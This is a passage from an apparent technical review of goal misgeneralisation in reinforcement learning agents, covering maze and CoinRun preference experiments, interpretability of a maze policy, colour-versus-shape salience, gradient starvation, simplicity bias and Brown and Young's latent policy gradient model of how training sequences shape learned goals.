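Brown and Young tested this assumption by splitting each agent's 276 pairs into four groups. They fitted scores to three groups, used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each pair of the fourth, and repeated this until each group had been held out once. Averaged over nearly 300 agents, the predictions were right for 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. This excludes near-ties, in which the two objects' shares of the decided episodes differed by less than 10 percentage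 points, such as 54% to 46%.

This finding is substantial because training gave the agents no reason to rank objects consistently. Each stage of training rewarded only one object, and most test pairs contained no object the agent had been rewarded for reaching. Even with unfamiliar pairs, the agents mostly behaved consistently. Later in the same study, Brown and Young predict these preferences from the agent's training history.

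But a consistent ranking is weak evidence that an agent has a goal in any richer sense. An agent following a simple rule such as "move towards whatever looks reddest" would also rank objects consistently, without planning or representing an outcome to be achieved. The test also offers only objects, so it would miss a goal such as reaching a particular corner. And since each score summarises choices over many mazes, it provides little evidence about whether the agent chooses differently when one object is closer.

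### Repeating the training

Testing one agent more often measures that agent's preference more precisely, but it doesn't show which preference the training mix tends to produce. Researchers have to train again with different random seeds to find that out, because changing the seed alone can change the preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents for each of their main experiments and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. They plotted preference against episode length to distinguish capable agents with different preferences from agents that had lost their competence.

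Detecting rare results takes even more runs. Among 512 agents that differed only in their seed, several behaved unlike any of the others. If one training run in 500 produces an unusual goal, there is a 98% chance that ten runs will miss it and an 82% chance that a hundred will.

Brown and Young used one seed for each training sequence and relied on the large number of similar sequences in place of multiple seeds. This is reasonable for identifying patterns across the whole population of agents, but it gives weaker evidence about the effect of any one sequence.

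### Evidence from inside the network

Behavioural tests cover only the situations that someone thought to test. Researchers can instead look at how the network produces its behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always placed in the 5 × 5 region at the top right.

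Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was away from the corner and the routes to the two separated at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it does not simply seek the corner. A statistical model predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The model used only three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the decision square to the cheese both in a straight line and along the path. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, although the agent cannot walk through walls. They conclude that the agent has several goals, that the situation determines which one it pursues, and that it is more likely to pursue the cheese when the cheese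 is visibly close.

The researchers then looked for the cheese in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from image to action. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used this information, the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. The agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

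Mini and colleagues intervened more directly by inserting a false cheese location. They set one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location.

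These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activations changed where the agent went. However, any agent that goes to cheese has to detect it somehow, so the experiments may have found the agent's cheese detector rather than its goal. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese, but it often behaved as if it could not see any. Adding the same difference did not make it seek cheese more. The edit may well have changed what the agent perceived without changing its goal.

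Different parts of one agent can suggest different goals. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents had a policy, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward to guide the policy's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. In levels where the agent could walk through the end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept the agent running. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop.

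Combining the two kinds of evidence can help to separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for a language model that navigates a grid. It decodes the model's planned moves and its beliefs about its own position and the goal's from its activations, then judges its actions against those beliefs. A model that moves to the wrong square because of a wrong belief about the goal's position needs a different remedy from one that moves there despite a correct belief.

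### Whether "goal" only redescribes behaviour

A sceptic may object that "its goal is the corner" just means that the agent goes to the corner. Any behaviour maximises some reward function, such as one that rewards exactly those actions, so some goal will always fit.

Langosco and colleagues compare goal-directed and routine explanations of a path, so a goal counts only if it explains the path better than a routine does. The method comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that talk of beliefs and desires is justified when it helps to predict what a system will do. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor account of a falling stone because, unlike Newton's laws, it doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is far simpler than a list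 of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

The formal version treats the two accounts as competing hypotheses. If both are equally likely at the start, the probability that a path τ came from an agent is

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

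where p_agt(τ) is the average probability of the path over all the goals an agent might have, and p_dev(τ) is its average probability over all the "devices", which respond to inputs by a fixed rule. In the grid world of Langosco and colleagues, each possible goal is a square, and an agent usually takes a shortest path to its square but sometimes makes a random move. A device chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Such a rule explains the policy that walked to the old goal square very badly, but it does slightly better than a goal for the one that got stuck. The method can thus refuse to attribute a goal, which answers the charge that any behaviour would qualify.

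Langosco and colleagues wrote simple programs to generate the paths in this test, so the result supports their definition but does not show that their trained networks have goals. The verdict also depends on which devices the observer considers. For example, a device that could see its own position could match the agent's path exactly by following a table of directions to the old goal square. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative. They note that if the devices include every possible computer program, some will simulate agents, which limits how much better the agent explanation can do than the device explanation.

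MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. Their measure is how much better a goal predicts an agent's decisions than random guessing does, allowing for any level of skill. Consider a mouse with cheese on its left or right that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives that choice a probability of 0.8, while guessing gives it 0.5, so the score is

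$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the position of the cheese, so evaluators also need the return to tell the two apart. The measure also depends on a good choice of tests. If the cheese is in the corner in every test, "cheese" and "corner" predict the same decisions and get the same score.

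Competence across many situations is a further reason to think that attributing a goal to an agent does more than describe its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues count an agent as misgeneralising only if it is robustly capable of pursuing the wrong goal in the new situations. They cite a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent with robust capability in an environment must have learned what causes what in that environment. Such an agent has some internal structure that its goal-directed behaviour draws on. A preference test in small mazes is too narrow to establish this kind of robustness.

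Someone judging a training mix can use a goal to predict an agent's behaviour even if nobody knows how the network implements that goal. For example, "move right" correctly predicted that the CoinRun agent would keep running through the end wall, while "go to the wall" did not.

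## Which goal the agent learns when the tasks leave several open

Training rules out goals that lose reward on the task mix, and the learner's biases determine which of the remaining goals it learns. An agent trained only on task T1, with a red cross on the left and a blue ring on the right, might learn to pursue red objects, crosses or whatever is on the left. Which one it learns depends largely on salience, meaning how readily a learner picks up a feature, such as colour or shape, as the thing to pursue. Salience still matters when the mix contains a few tasks that distinguish between these goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that if such tasks are rare, a policy that pursues the proxy goal is still close to optimal, so training does little to correct it.

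Three groups have trained maze agents to reach an object and then tested whether they follow its colour or its shape. Their results appear to conflict. Two groups used only single-reward mixes, in which the target never changed. The third, Brown and Young, also trained agents on two targets in sequence, but directly compared colour and shape only in agents with one target.

### Colour and shape in three maze studies

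Langosco and colleagues placed the yellow line at random positions so that the agent could not use its location as a proxy. In the test, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time. This figure comes from 102 trials and excludes mazes in which the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem. The result is goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, because the training reward fits the goal of seeking yellow objects just as well.

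Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment in their cleaner mazes with 100 agents that differed only in random seed. Most stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. If the agents had learned "yellow" as people understand it, a green line should have been no more attractive than a red one.

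The explanation they propose lies in how computers store images. Each pixel has three numbers, for the intensity of red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel or the green channel, and the reward favours neither. Against a black background, the choice of channel determines what the agent can detect in the test:

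| Channel the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| red | both visible | only the gem visible |
| green | only the gem visible | both visible |

When both objects are visible, they are equally bright in that channel and differ only in shape. When only the gem is visible, the agent may go to it regardless of what it has learned about shape. The agent may therefore appear to prefer yellow only because it did not see the other object.

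The mazes in the first experiment had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread across the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why the red and green lines gave such different results. They trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, and the two tests then gave much more similar results. When offered a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

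If the channel explains the original result, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the second (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

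Another of their experiments fits the channel account badly. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralisation. But when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the gem. In the red channel, the yellow line looks exactly like the line from training, so agents that used this channel and had learned the shape should have gone to the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain the result. The green in the yellow line may have deterred some agents. In other tests, agents trained on a red line seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook them for walls.

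In their largest experiment, they trained 512 agents with a white line as the target and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. A white line is visible in all three colour channels, which gives the agent more ways to detect it. Only one highly competent agent, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem, which had the target's exact colour, to a yellow line, which had its shape. A strong preference for the exact colour had been normal in the original experiment.

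Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each on a single goal object, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. On average, the agents valued objects that shared their target's shape more than objects that shared its colour, but individual agents differed widely. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

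They also fitted a model to the choices of all their agents, including those whose target changed between two stages of training. It gives each feature a strength, which measures how much training on a goal with that feature raises the value of other objects that share it:

| Feature | cross | ring | plus | blue | red | diamond | black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 8.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

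Red is weaker than the cross shape but stronger than the diamond shape, which matches the behaviour of the two agents. For an agent that starts with no preferences, shape accounts for about 67% of a red cross's value in the model, but only about 44% of a red diamond's. A feature's salience depends partly on what else is in the picture. Black is the weakest of these features, and the maze walls are black too, so an agent can't find a black cross by colour alone and has to learn the shape.

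### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze size | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 |
| Width of a maze square in the agent's view | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | about 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Network | residual convolutional | residual convolutional | plain convolutional |
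| Training targets | yellow line | yellow, red or white line | 12 objects |

Image size can explain part of the original result. In a 25 × 25 maze, the line and the gem are at most a few coloured pixels, so the agent has little information about their shapes. But image size does not explain why most agents also chose the gem in the 5 × 5 mazes, where the shapes are clearly visible. Colour is a better explanation there, because a yellow gem appears in both the red and green channels, as a yellow line does, while a red line appears only in the red channel.

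The choice of objects probably matters as much. A study would have concluded that colour beats shape if it had used only red diamonds, and the opposite if it had used only red crosses. Brown and Young averaged over many objects, including black ones that almost forced the agent to use shape.

They attribute their result to a known leaning of convolutional networks towards shape. They cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, in which Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs grouped objects by shape rather than colour. But other convolutional networks lean towards colour. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on drawings in which these cues disagreed.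 A residual convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) likewise found colour easier to recover than shape from the internal activity of networks trained on images where both predicted the label.

The type of network therefore doesn't explain on its own which goal the agent learns. Nobody has changed the images, the network and the objects one at a time in the same maze, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

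### Easy features can starve others

One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, in which a feature that the network learns quickly removes the incentive to learn others. The gradient is the adjustment that an example calls for in the network's weights. In a two-class problem with the usual cross-entropy loss, let z measure how strongly the network favours the correct answer. The loss and the size of its gradient are

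$$\ell(z)=\ln(1+e^{-z}),\qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dz}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

At z = 0, the network gives both answers equal probability and the gradient is 0.5. If an easy feature raises z to 5, the gradient falls to about 0.007. A second feature that also predicts the answer then receives about one seventy-fifth of the original training signal, even though the network has barely learned it.

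In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the task required both coordinates, the network learned a curved boundary that used both. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate was just enough to separate the classes, and the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this. They also prove that, when two features interact in training and one is stronger, strengthening it further reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks that behave almost linearly.

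Reinforcement learning does not use this loss, so the theorem does not cover the maze agents, but a similar effect is plausible. Once an agent reliably reaches the coin by running right, its returns match its critic's predictions, and training does little to teach it what a coin looks like. The mechanism also fits the black-background mazes reasonably well. Red and green are equally strong there, so neither should keep the agent from learning the other, and many agents did use both. The mechanism can predict whether agents will follow colour or shape only if someone has measured which the network learns faster.

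The data affect that speed, so the choice of training mix also affects salience. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for its finding that frequent features can keep a network from learning rare ones. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label rises. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks first learn the features that vary most in the raw data. In its set of coloured digits, colour alone accounted for 25% of the variance. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that a feature's availability can matter more than how well it predicts the answer.

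Researchers disagree about how completely a starved feature disappears. Hermann and Lampinen found that such a feature was sometimes harder to recover from a trained network than from an untrained one. In 2020, Harshay Shah and others joined handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, with both halves predicting the label, and found that networks used only the digits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited this test, examined the strongest components of the trained networks, and found that the networks do pick up the photographs. A feature may therefore be present in a network without controlling its decisions. This may have been true of the coin in the CoinRun agents.

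Being learned first is only part of a feature's advantage. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to report an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature dominated the network's internal activity. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. Because the network had to report both features, the experiment measured how strongly it represented each one and did not test which it would follow.

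### Mistaking a correlate for a cause

Causal confusion occurs when a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies success for its cause. In CoinRun, touching the coin causes the reward, while being at the right-hand end of the level only accompanies it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) argues that observational data alone cannot distinguish causation from correlation, because a model trained to predict text receives identical gradients for both.

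A reinforcement learner has an advantage here because it can act and observe the results, but this helps only if some available action distinguishes the candidate goals. The CoinRun agent can't move the coin away from the wall, and the maze agent can't recolour the yellow line. Only the designers can make such changes to the tasks.

Causal confusion explains why several goals stay open, but it does not predict which one the agent will learn. It also fits the colour-and-shape results less well than it fits CoinRun, because when every rewarded object is both yellow and a line, neither property is the real cause of the reward until the designers decide how to reward a red line. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a similar network that learned to sort stars from moons by their location. They note that the network could not have inferred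 from its training data that the designers wanted it to use shape.

### A preference for simple goals

Some researchers expect agents to learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online essay, argues that a simple goal fixes fewer of the network's weights, so more settings of the weights produce it and training is more likely to find one of them. For example, "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". The essay reports no experiments, and a commenter suggests that the order in which the agent learns things may matter more.

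Scimeca and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, for classifiers. They measured the complexity of each cue by the size of the smallest network that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The residual network relied most on colour, followed by size, shape and orientation. They also took networks that relied on shape, size or orientation, disturbed their weights and retrained them on the ambiguous drawings. The larger the disturbance, the more these networks came to rely on colour. Networks that already relied on colour continued to do so, which suggests that solutions based on colour occupy much more of the space of possible weights.

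Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a learner will abandon a simple rule. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, whose length is

$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe rule p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's errors. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example. The learner should switch to it after 1,000/0.1 = 10,000 examples. If no example penalises the shortcut, the saving is zero and the switch never comes. This is the position of a CoinRun agent whose coin is always at the end.

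Experiments tested the theory on images of digits that carried a misleading colour and a small watermark. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory also implies that more data can do harm. In one experiment, the networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape, as intended. In another, larger datasets made them switch from the digit to the watermark, which was harder to learn but predicted the training labels better.

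Variety can also help by making the shortcut more complex. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on rules using examples where particular tokens always filled particular roles, then reversed those pairings in the test. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with a larger vocabulary succeeded. The likely reason is that the shortcut requires learning a role for every token, so it grows with the vocabulary, while the rule stays the same size. Adding more CoinRun layouts doesn't have this effect, because "move right" is equally simple in all of them.

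For the mazes, the prediction depends on what counts as simple. If colour is always simpler than shape, the theory fits the yellow gem result but contradicts Brown and Young's. But their crosses were all the same size and orientation, so a single small template could find them, whereas the shapes in Scimeca and colleagues' drawings varied in size and orientation. Shape may therefore have been easier than colour in Brown and Young's maze. Researchers would have to measure the complexity of each feature in the maze before testing the agents to avoid explaining every result after the fact, and none of the three maze studies did this.

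Simplicity and gradient starvation also overlap. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's complexity from how quickly a network learns it, so their simple rules are also the ones that would starve others of gradient. The preference for simple rules is not fixed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on the joined digits and photographs and could steer them towards either half by changing the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input.

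In reinforcement learning, unlike in classification, the goal an agent learns may also depend on how often it achieves each one. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxy goals that they achieve more often than the intended goal. They suggest this is one reason their agent learned to collect keys in the game of keys and chests.

### Why one training run is not enough

The random seed alone could determine whether a competent agent pursued the green line or the yellow gem. Even several training runs give only a rough estimate of how often a task mix produces each goal. If seven of ten agents follow colour, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all runs that would do so is about 35% to 93%. If 70 of 100 do, the interval is about 60% to 79%.

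When agents from different training runs behave alike on one test, that is weak evidence that they learned the same goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first 100 agents behaved almost identically when the alternative to the gem was a red line, but differed much more when it was a green line. Designers therefore need several tests as well as several seeds.

Seeds seem to matter most when the rival features are about equally easy to learn. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiments with ten initialisations and found almost the same ranking of cues each time, with colour far ahead. By contrast, the red and green channels of a yellow line are closely matched, and the seed often determined which one the agent learned. The strength of a preference can vary even when its direction is consistent. In Ritter and colleagues' classifiers, the preference for shape varied greatly between seeds despite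 nearly identical accuracy. It also fluctuated during training, so the result can depend on when training stops.

*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of small language models and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), all seeds reached similar accuracy on familiar sentences but differed on unfamiliar ones. Some runs settled on a rule based on sentence structure, some on a rule based on word order, and others kept switching. Some seeds never settled, whatever the training mix.

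Repeating a frontier model's training many times would be too expensive, so its developers may have to estimate the variation between runs from smaller models trained on the same mix. This assumes that models of different sizes vary in the same way, which may not be true. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that late in training, the predictions of larger models with different seeds grew more alike again, while those of smaller models never did. Estimates from small models may therefore be too high. But the study compared predictions of ordinary text, and two models can agree closely there while differing in the rare situations where different goals lead to different behaviour.

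## How similar tasks strengthen some goals and block others

How strongly an agent learns to pursue a feature depends on the feature's salience and on what the agent already pursues. Suppose an agent that seeks red objects starts training on a red cross. It already goes to the cross because it is red, so the reward does little to teach it to seek crosses. The clearest evidence of such effects comes from the sequential mixes of Brown and Young, who also built a simple model to predict these effects.

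### Training on one goal and then another

In each stage of training, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Brown and Young trained copies of their 12 single-goal agents on each of eight red or black objects, producing 96 two-stage agents. The other 190 of their 298 agents trained in mazes that also contained a distractor, an unrewarded object that differed from the goal. The findings below come from the 108 agents trained without distractors. Brown and Young scored a feature such as "red" by averaging an agent's Elo scores over all objects with that feature.

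Values from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for diamonds and for blue objects. Brown and Young checked this across all the sequences by comparing agents whose first goal had a certain feature with agents trained identically except that another feature replaced it. The feature scored much higher in the agents that had trained on it, even though the second stage never rewarded it. The second stage didn't penalise it either. A maze that contains only a red cross is non-distinguishing for the goal "blue diamonds", because an agent that also values blue diamonds loses no reward there.

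When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and gave less value to the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Learning curves suggest why. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some sequences it never dropped, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

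Order therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature. In these sequences, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it came second than if it came first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common. They compare their results to blocking in animal learning, where an animal learns that a tone signals food and then learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

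### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's latent policy gradients model predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change them.

The model describes each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 everywhere else. The value of an object to the agent is

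$$V(\phi)=\phi\cdot S\,w$$

where w holds the latent variables and S is the saliency matrix, which sets how readily the agent learns to value each feature. In the simplest case, S has one saliency per feature on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The value of a red cross is then the value of red plus the value of the cross shape, and each of these is a saliency multiplied by a latent variable.

Values determine choices. In a maze with objects A and B, the probability that the agent reaches A first is

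$$P(A)=\frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}+1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object, an outcome with a value of 0.

The model treats training as a series of small changes to w that increase

$$J=P+\tau\,h(P)$$

where P is the probability of reaching the goal object and h(P) = −P ln P − (1−P) ln(1−P) is its entropy, which is largest when success and failure are equally likely. Without the entropy term, the value of the goal would keep growing. With it, and with no distractor in the maze, growth stops when the value reaches 1/τ, so 1/τ acts as a target value. The changes always follow the direction Sᵀφ, which involves only the goal's own features when S is diagonal. If a stage starts from latent variables w₀ and runs until the goal g reaches its target, it ends at

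$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot S\,w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^{2}}\;S^{T}\phi_g$$

The numerator is the shortfall between the target and the goal object's current value. Training closes this shortfall with the smallest possible change to w. If the agent already values one of the goal's features, the shortfall is smaller, so every feature of the goal gains less.

### A worked example

In this example, red has a saliency of 1, each shape has a saliency of 2, the target value is 5, and all values start at 0. Saliency counts twice in the formula, because it affects both how fast a feature's latent variable changes and how much that change affects the feature's value. The features therefore make up the shortfall from the target in proportion to the squares of their saliencies. For a red object, red makes up one fifth of the shortfall and the shape makes up four fifths.

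| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| red ring | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| red ring, then red cross | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

Training on the red cross gives red a value of 1 and the cross shape a value of 4. When training on the red ring begins, the ring already has a value of 1 because it is red, so the shortfall is 4 instead of 5. Red gains 0.8 and the ring shape gains 3.2, less than the 4 it would have reached without the earlier stage. The cross shape stays at 4 because no cross appears in the second stage.

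If blue is worth nothing to this agent, it chooses a blue cross over a blue ring about 69% of the time, excluding episodes where it reaches neither. It also prefers the red cross, now worth 5.8, to the red ring it trained on most recently. Reversing the order of training reverses both preferences. The order would have made no difference if the second goal had been a blue ring, which shares no feature with the red cross.

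This example uses convenient numbers rather than realistic ones. Brown and Young fitted their model to all 298 agents and estimated τ at 0.698, which corresponds to a target value of only 1.43. With that target value and the same saliencies, the agent would choose the blue cross about 56% of the time.

### Which objects the agent treats as similar

The same formula shows how training on one object changes the value of another. If all values start at 0, training on goal g gives an object φ′ the value

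$$V(\phi')=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^{2}}$$

In the worked example, training on a red cross gives a blue cross four fifths of the target value and a red ring one fifth. The matrix SSᵀ therefore measures how similarly the agent treats two objects.

This measure depends on which object the agent trains on. With the fitted matrix, training on a red diamond would give a red cross 42% of the target value, while training on a red cross would give a red diamond only 29%. The cross shape is so salient that it gets most of the credit for a red cross, leaving less for red.

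The off-diagonal entries of the fitted matrix describe how training on one feature changes the value of another. For example, training on rings lowers the value of crosses, and training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which were never a goal. Diamonds and circles may be hard to tell apart when each object is only 16 pixels wide.

Suppose the goal is a red cross and the maze also contains a distractor, an unrewarded red ring. In the model, the value of the cross shape rises and that of the ring shape falls. Red belongs to both objects, so its value rises only in proportion to the probability that the agent reaches neither. With the saliencies of the worked example, the cross shape at first gains value eight times as fast as red, compared with four times without the distractor. Red gains even less as the agent becomes more likely to reach one of the objects.

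### How well the model predicts preferences

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler versions of it. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted choice probabilities are from the observed ones, where 0 is a perfect prediction. The last column gives the share of clear preferences whose direction each version predicted correctly.

| Version | Loss | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
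| full model | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| no effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 84.2% |
| uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | n/a |

The full model uses the same 57 parameters for every agent. Its accuracy falls to 79.0% without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. But it also generalises to kinds of training it was not fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its loss on two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.202 for the version that ignores order and 0.378 for equal probabilities.

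Training history clearly matters, since using only the last stage gives much worse predictions. More surprisingly, ignoring the order of the stages makes predictions only slightly worse. One reason is that order should matter only when the goals differ but share a feature. Only 40 of the 96 two-stage sequences without distractors meet this condition, since 48 have goals with no feature in common and 8 repeat the same goal. Even in those 40, the predicted effect of order can be modest, as the 56% preference above shows. Brown and Young accept that order explains only a small part of the variation in preferences, but add that their model may not yet fully capture its effects.

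The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. To measure how much this assumption worsens the fit, Brown and Young fitted values directly to each agent's choices. The lowest possible loss was 0.125 when values had to add up by feature and 0.092 when each object could have its own value. Some agents therefore seem to value particular combinations, such as red crosses, more or less than the sum of their features' values. A version of the model with terms for pairs of features had a loss of 0.161, worse than the full model, but it also left out the effects of one feature on another, so the comparison does not show that combinations are unimportant.

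All of this evidence comes from one network architecture, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with at most two stages and one random seed per training sequence.

### Other measures of task similarity

Brown and Young needed hundreds of trained agents to estimate their similarity matrix. Researchers in multi-task learning usually rely on cheaper measures. *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (2024) uses two of them side by side. Transfer is the change in performance on task B after training on task A. An improvement means that the tasks are similar, a decline means that they are related but dissimilar, and no change means that they are unrelated. Gradient alignment compares the directions in which two tasks push the network's parameters:

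$$\cos(g_A,g_B)=\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two tasks. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In the worked example, the red cross and the red ring have an alignment of 0.2, which comes entirely from red.

Gradient alignment can predict whether tasks benefit from joint training. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026) tested this with networks trained to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity. Across pairs of properties, alignment correlated at 0.71 with the benefit of learning both together. The measure worked well only when the two tasks used many of the same molecules. When the researchers reduced the overlap below 30%, alignment no longer reliably reflected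 how the properties were related.

This is a problem for training mixes, whose tasks often have no inputs in common. For example, a task set in mazes with only a red cross shares no images with one set in mazes with only a red ring. Zhang and Cheng's claim that gradients from separate inputs carry no information about how tasks are related seems too strong, because both of these tasks can still teach an agent to value red. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning via Progressive Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) also applies the measure to tasks with different inputs. A designer could avoid the problem by computing both gradients on mazes that contain both objects.

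Training on one task can also change performance on another when the parameter changes for the two tasks have almost no alignment. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic or programming. With reinforcement learning, the parameter changes for different subjects were almost exactly at right angles, with an average alignment of about 0.00001, yet training on mathematics raised accuracy in science from 34.9% to 42.5%. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked answers, the changes overlapped much more, and training on mathematics lowered accuracy in science to 28.0%.

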